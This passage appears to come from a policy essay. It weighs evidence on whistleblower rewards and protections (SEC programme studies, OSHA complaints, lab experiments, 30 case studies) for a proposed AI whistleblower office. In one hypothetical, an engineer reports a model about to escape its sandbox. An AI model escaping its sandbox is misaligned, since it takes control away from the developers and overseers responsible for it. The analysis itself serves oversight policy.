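Since 2011 the SEC has paid whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. By 2022 the agency had made 328 awards worth more than $1.3 billion, an average of about $4 million each. Most people who send a tip get nothing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

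Large payments don't prove that the SEC programme prevents fraud, and its effect is difficult to test because it applied to every listed company at about the same time. Berger and Lee used differences in state law to estimate it. Before 2011, some states had False Claims Acts under which a person could claim a reward for exposing fraud at a company whose shares the state pension fund owned. The SEC programme changed less for those companies than for companies without such shareholders, which faced paid whistleblowers for the first time. The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to those already exposed under state law.

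These reductions are relative to an already small probability. Berger and Lee cite an estimate that 11.2% of large listed US companies are committing fraud at any time. A 17% reduction, the middle of their range, would lower that to about 9.3%. If those figures are right, the programme prevents roughly one fraud in six.

The study's main weakness is how it measures fraud. Nobody can observe undiscovered fraud, so the study uses the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is that managers manipulated them. The score would also fall if managers learned to manipulate accounts less visibly. The size of the effect also depends on the method. An earlier analysis by Lee alone, described in Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*, put the reduction at about 7%. The direction of the effect looks more secure, since *The deterrent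 effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023) also found significantly less financial reporting fraud after the programme began.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of protection, because Congress introduced the SEC's rewards together with stronger protection against retaliation. Berger and Lee found that the state laws deterred more fraud where whistleblowers stood to earn more, which suggests the rewards mattered. Lee's earlier analysis left out Sarbanes-Oxley because that law offers no rewards.

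*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) comes closest to a test of protection. Federal law sends many whistleblowers' retaliation complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde compared 317 large listed firms that had faced such a complaint between 2003 and 2010 with similar firms that had not. The firms with complaints went on to misreport their finances less and take fewer aggressive tax positions, and the difference lasted for at least two years after the year of the complaint.

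An employee who files a retaliation complaint is usually asking for her job or her money back. Wilde argues that managers also take the complaint as a sign that regulators may start looking at the company. If so, a law written to compensate people can change how a firm behaves as a side effect.

But POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes that the firms in the sample were significantly more likely than others to be misreporting before the employee came forward. Firms at their worst tend to improve anyway. Wilde also couldn't see whistleblowers who never complained to OSHA, so some of the comparison firms probably had them too. And the study measures what happens at a firm after a complaint, so it doesn't show that the law deters misconduct at firms where nobody has complained.

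### Penalties, lawsuits and internal reports

In the concealment model, L, the firm's extra loss if a hazard comes out, is assumed to be the same whoever reveals it. Evidence from enforcement suggests that L is larger when an insider is involved. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,133 federal actions from 1978 to 2012, 145 of which involved a whistleblower. After allowing for the severity of the fraud and other factors, it found that companies paid about $77 million more on average when a whistleblower was involved, and that guilty employees received prison sentences almost 22 months longer. The actions also took about ten months longer.

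The journal version, published in 2018, used a smaller set of 658 investigations. It predicted an average company penalty of $30.7 million with a whistleblower and $8.7 million without one. Regulators were also 8.5% more likely to impose any financial penalty when a whistleblower was involved. This result is more modest but safer to rely on, because a few enormous penalties distort the averages.

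Whistleblowers may be more willing to report the worst frauds. The researchers allowed for this with measures such as the fall in the company's share price and the number of senior executives accused, but these can't capture everything a regulator would consider serious. The data also leave out reports that regulators ignored.

Most employees speak to their own company first. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied data from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 listed companies (*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer lawsuits pending over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Stubben and Welch think managers at these companies hear about problems early and deal with them.

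This is a correlation, and the companies that used their systems more were also more profitable. Fewer lawsuits could mean that managers fixed the problems or that they got better at hiding them from people who might sue. The study gives some reason not to treat a low number of reports as a good sign, because companies with more signs of earnings manipulation tended to use their systems less. The same caution applies to an AI developer that receives no reports through its SB 53 channel.

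### Laboratory experiments

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe every fraud, including those that would stay hidden in the field. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) used an experiment to study how legal protection affects both employees and the people who investigate their reports. Protection led some participants to file false reports. Reports then became less informative to investigators, and more reports did not necessarily lead to more investigations. Bigus and Momsen (2023) also warn in their research survey, *Whistleblowing*, that protection can encourage unfounded claims.

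A related experiment with 147 students at the University of Hamburg shows how large this effect can be. In each round, a student playing a manager could embezzle money from a third person. A student playing an employee could report the manager, whether or not there was anything to report. The manager then either cooperated with the employee by investing money with them or took some of the employee's money. Some employees had immunity, so the manager couldn't take their money if they had reported. Some had anonymity, and some had both.

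| Protection | Managers who embezzled | Employees who would report embezzlement | Employees who would report falsely | Managers who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 72% | 13% | 30% |
| Immunity | 24% | 87% | 31% | 26% |
| Anonymity | 32% | 84% | 22% | 34% |
| Both | 8% | 89% | 54% | 17% |

With both protections, embezzlement almost disappeared, which is direct evidence of deterrence. But employees filed a report in 58% of rounds and managers embezzled in only 8%, so only about one report in seven was true. Every report in the experiment was investigated automatically. An agency that found six false reports for each true one might stop investigating, and managers could then safely embezzle again.

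The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Its employees could protect their money just by filing a report, true or false, while a real employee must show a reasonable belief and may have to sue for years. The participants were students who earned no more than €18.50 each. The rounds with immunity always came after the rounds without it, so managers had already learned how often employees report, which may explain part of the fall in embezzlement.

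Only 17% of managers cooperated when employees had both protections, half as many as with anonymity alone. This drop matters for AI companies too, because a manager who trusts her staff less may show them fewer test results, as the theoretical work on rewards predicts.

A successful whistleblower programme may also make regulators less vigilant. In the formal model of *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing*, an enforcer who can count on whistleblowers investigates less when none has come forward. Auditors then have less reason to be thorough, and under some conditions more whistleblowing leads to less detection overall. California would run a similar risk if it took a lack of employee reports as a reason not to inspect a developer.

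### What a percentage of an AI fine is worth

The SEC's programme pays whistleblowers a percentage of the fine, so copying it into AI law would produce small rewards where fines are small. This limits its appeal, even if rewards are the part that works best. The table applies the SEC's rates to penalties in AI laws and proposals, none of which currently offers a reward.

| Penalty | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
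|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum for one violation, $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, maximum for a repeated violation, $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Proposed federal fine of 1% of revenue, for a firm with $5 billion, $50 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| A danger that breaks no law, no penalty | $0 | $0 |

At the SEC's rates, an award on SB 53's maximum penalty would replace only about 5% to 15% of the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. A whistleblower would in fact receive nothing under the SEC's rules, because sanctions have to exceed $1 million. A $2 million award would require a fine of about $6.7 million at the highest rate (30%) and $20 million at the lowest (10%).

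An employee might not lose everything, and the earlier estimate put her expected cost of reporting at about $424,000. But the award is uncertain too. If the state has a one-in-four chance of collecting the full $1 million, a 30% award is worth $75,000 to her on average. That amount would persuade few engineers who were afraid to report.

Some AI employees can already earn much more under the older laws. Suppose a developer sells a federal agency a model for $40 million after lying about its safety tests, and the government recovers the whole price. An employee who exposed the lie under the False Claims Act could receive $6 million to $12 million. The San Francisco engineer, whose employer hadn't lied to anyone, would get nothing for reporting that a model was about to escape its sandbox. Rewards that depend on penalties would encourage staff to look for false statements rather than the most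 dangerous tests.

A legislature could avoid this by paying a fixed sum for a report of a serious danger, regardless of the size of any fine. Someone would then have to decide whether the danger was real, without a court judgment or settlement to rely on. If the company fixed the sandbox and nothing happened, it could argue there had never been much risk.

### Thirty cases and a proposed AI whistleblower office

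Beri and Baker studied individual whistleblowers to find out what an AI programme would need. They drew 30 cases at random from two lists of whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the evidence was unclear they gave a range, so "57–67%" means that 17 people definitely suffered retaliation and three more may have.

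| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| Employee of the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Damage to career | 43–57% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |
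| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The sample has a serious bias, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. People get onto lists of notable whistleblowers by being heard, so the lists omit those who gave up or whose managers quietly fixed the problem. This bias probably explains much of the movement from internal to outside reports and most of the low figure for anonymity. The sample is also very small. With only thirty cases, the true rate of retaliation could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower, even if the lists represented all whistleblowers perfectly.

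The figure for doubts about whether anyone would act comes only from people who reported anyway, and those who stayed silent may well have had stronger doubts. The figure supports the point that an agency's response to reports affects how many it gets.

From these cases and earlier research, Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a central office that would receive and investigate tips about the whole AI industry:

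- pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty, and set penalties high enough to outweigh what a firm gains by breaking the law
- ban retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence
- accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and secure the office's own computers so that nobody can steal their names
- hire enough staff to deal with the tips
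- publicise the office through press releases and mandatory training, and build trust in it through public endorsements
- give people confidential advice on whether they have reasonable grounds to report.

Several of these recommendations rest more on other evidence than on the 30 cases. Only four people in the sample used a legal channel that might have paid them, so the cases provide little evidence about rewards. The staffing recommendation is based on the SEC, where critics say 30 to 50 employees sift tens of thousands of tips a year. At 25,000 tips, each employee would handle between 500 and about 830. An AI office would receive fewer tips, but judging a log of a model's behaviour takes longer than recognising a routine complaint about a stockbroker.

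Since most whistleblowers in the sample acted at least partly from conscience, rewards might put some people off by making them look greedy. Experimental results are mixed. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) found that rewards increased reporting, with little sign that they put people off. In a field experiment in an education system, Fiorin (2023) found that employees became less willing to report absent colleagues when they were paid to report and the colleagues faced consequences. AI staff who admire their colleagues might react the same way, although reporting a company's dangerous test is different from reporting an absent colleague.

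The proposed office is meant to uncover breaches of AI rules, such as violations of domestic safety law, smuggling of AI chips and violations of a future international agreement. An earlier study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists whistleblower programmes among six ways to check whether states are obeying such an agreement. These programmes are simpler than the technical methods and could start sooner, but the study rates their effectiveness as "unclear" because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

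### How far the fraud evidence applies to AI

Accounting fraud is well suited to whistleblowing. It breaks rules that everyone in the finance department knows, and it leaves invoices and bank records that investigators can check years later. Those records usually show whether the reported sales took place. The SEC also has authority to punish the fraud it finds.

An employee who reports that a developer left a bad result out of its safety report is in much the same position as one who reports fraud. In both cases there is a document, a rule against misleading statements and an authority that can fine the company. The fraud studies are therefore a reasonable guide to how whistleblower laws will work for breaches of SB 53's publishing and reporting duties, except that SB 53's penalties are far smaller.

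Evidence from other industries is a poor guide to dangers that break no law. Suppose an engineer reports a 2% chance that a test will release a dangerous model, and the test goes ahead safely. Her estimate may still have been right, since a 2% risk produces no accident 98 times out of 100. But a regulator or researcher who judged her report by whether an accident followed would count it as false.

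In one of the 30 cases, David Lochridge, the director of marine operations at the submersible company OceanGate, warned in 2018 that the hull of its vessel *Titan* needed more testing. OceanGate fired him. He filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA, the company sued him, and he dropped the complaint when they settled. *Titan* later reached the wreck of the *Titanic* several times, and by 2022 someone comparing his warning with that record could have concluded that he was wrong. In June 2023 the vessel imploded and killed all five people on board. Federal law let Lochridge complain about being fired, but his complaint did not lead anyone to make the company test the hull.

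Researchers may never be able to measure deterrence among AI developers as they have for fraud. Berger and Lee could compare listed companies across the United States, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and most are headquartered in California. It would still help if California's Attorney General published how many employee reports concerned an incident that the company was legally required to disclose but hadn't. The confirmed reports would show how often employees had brought such incidents to light.
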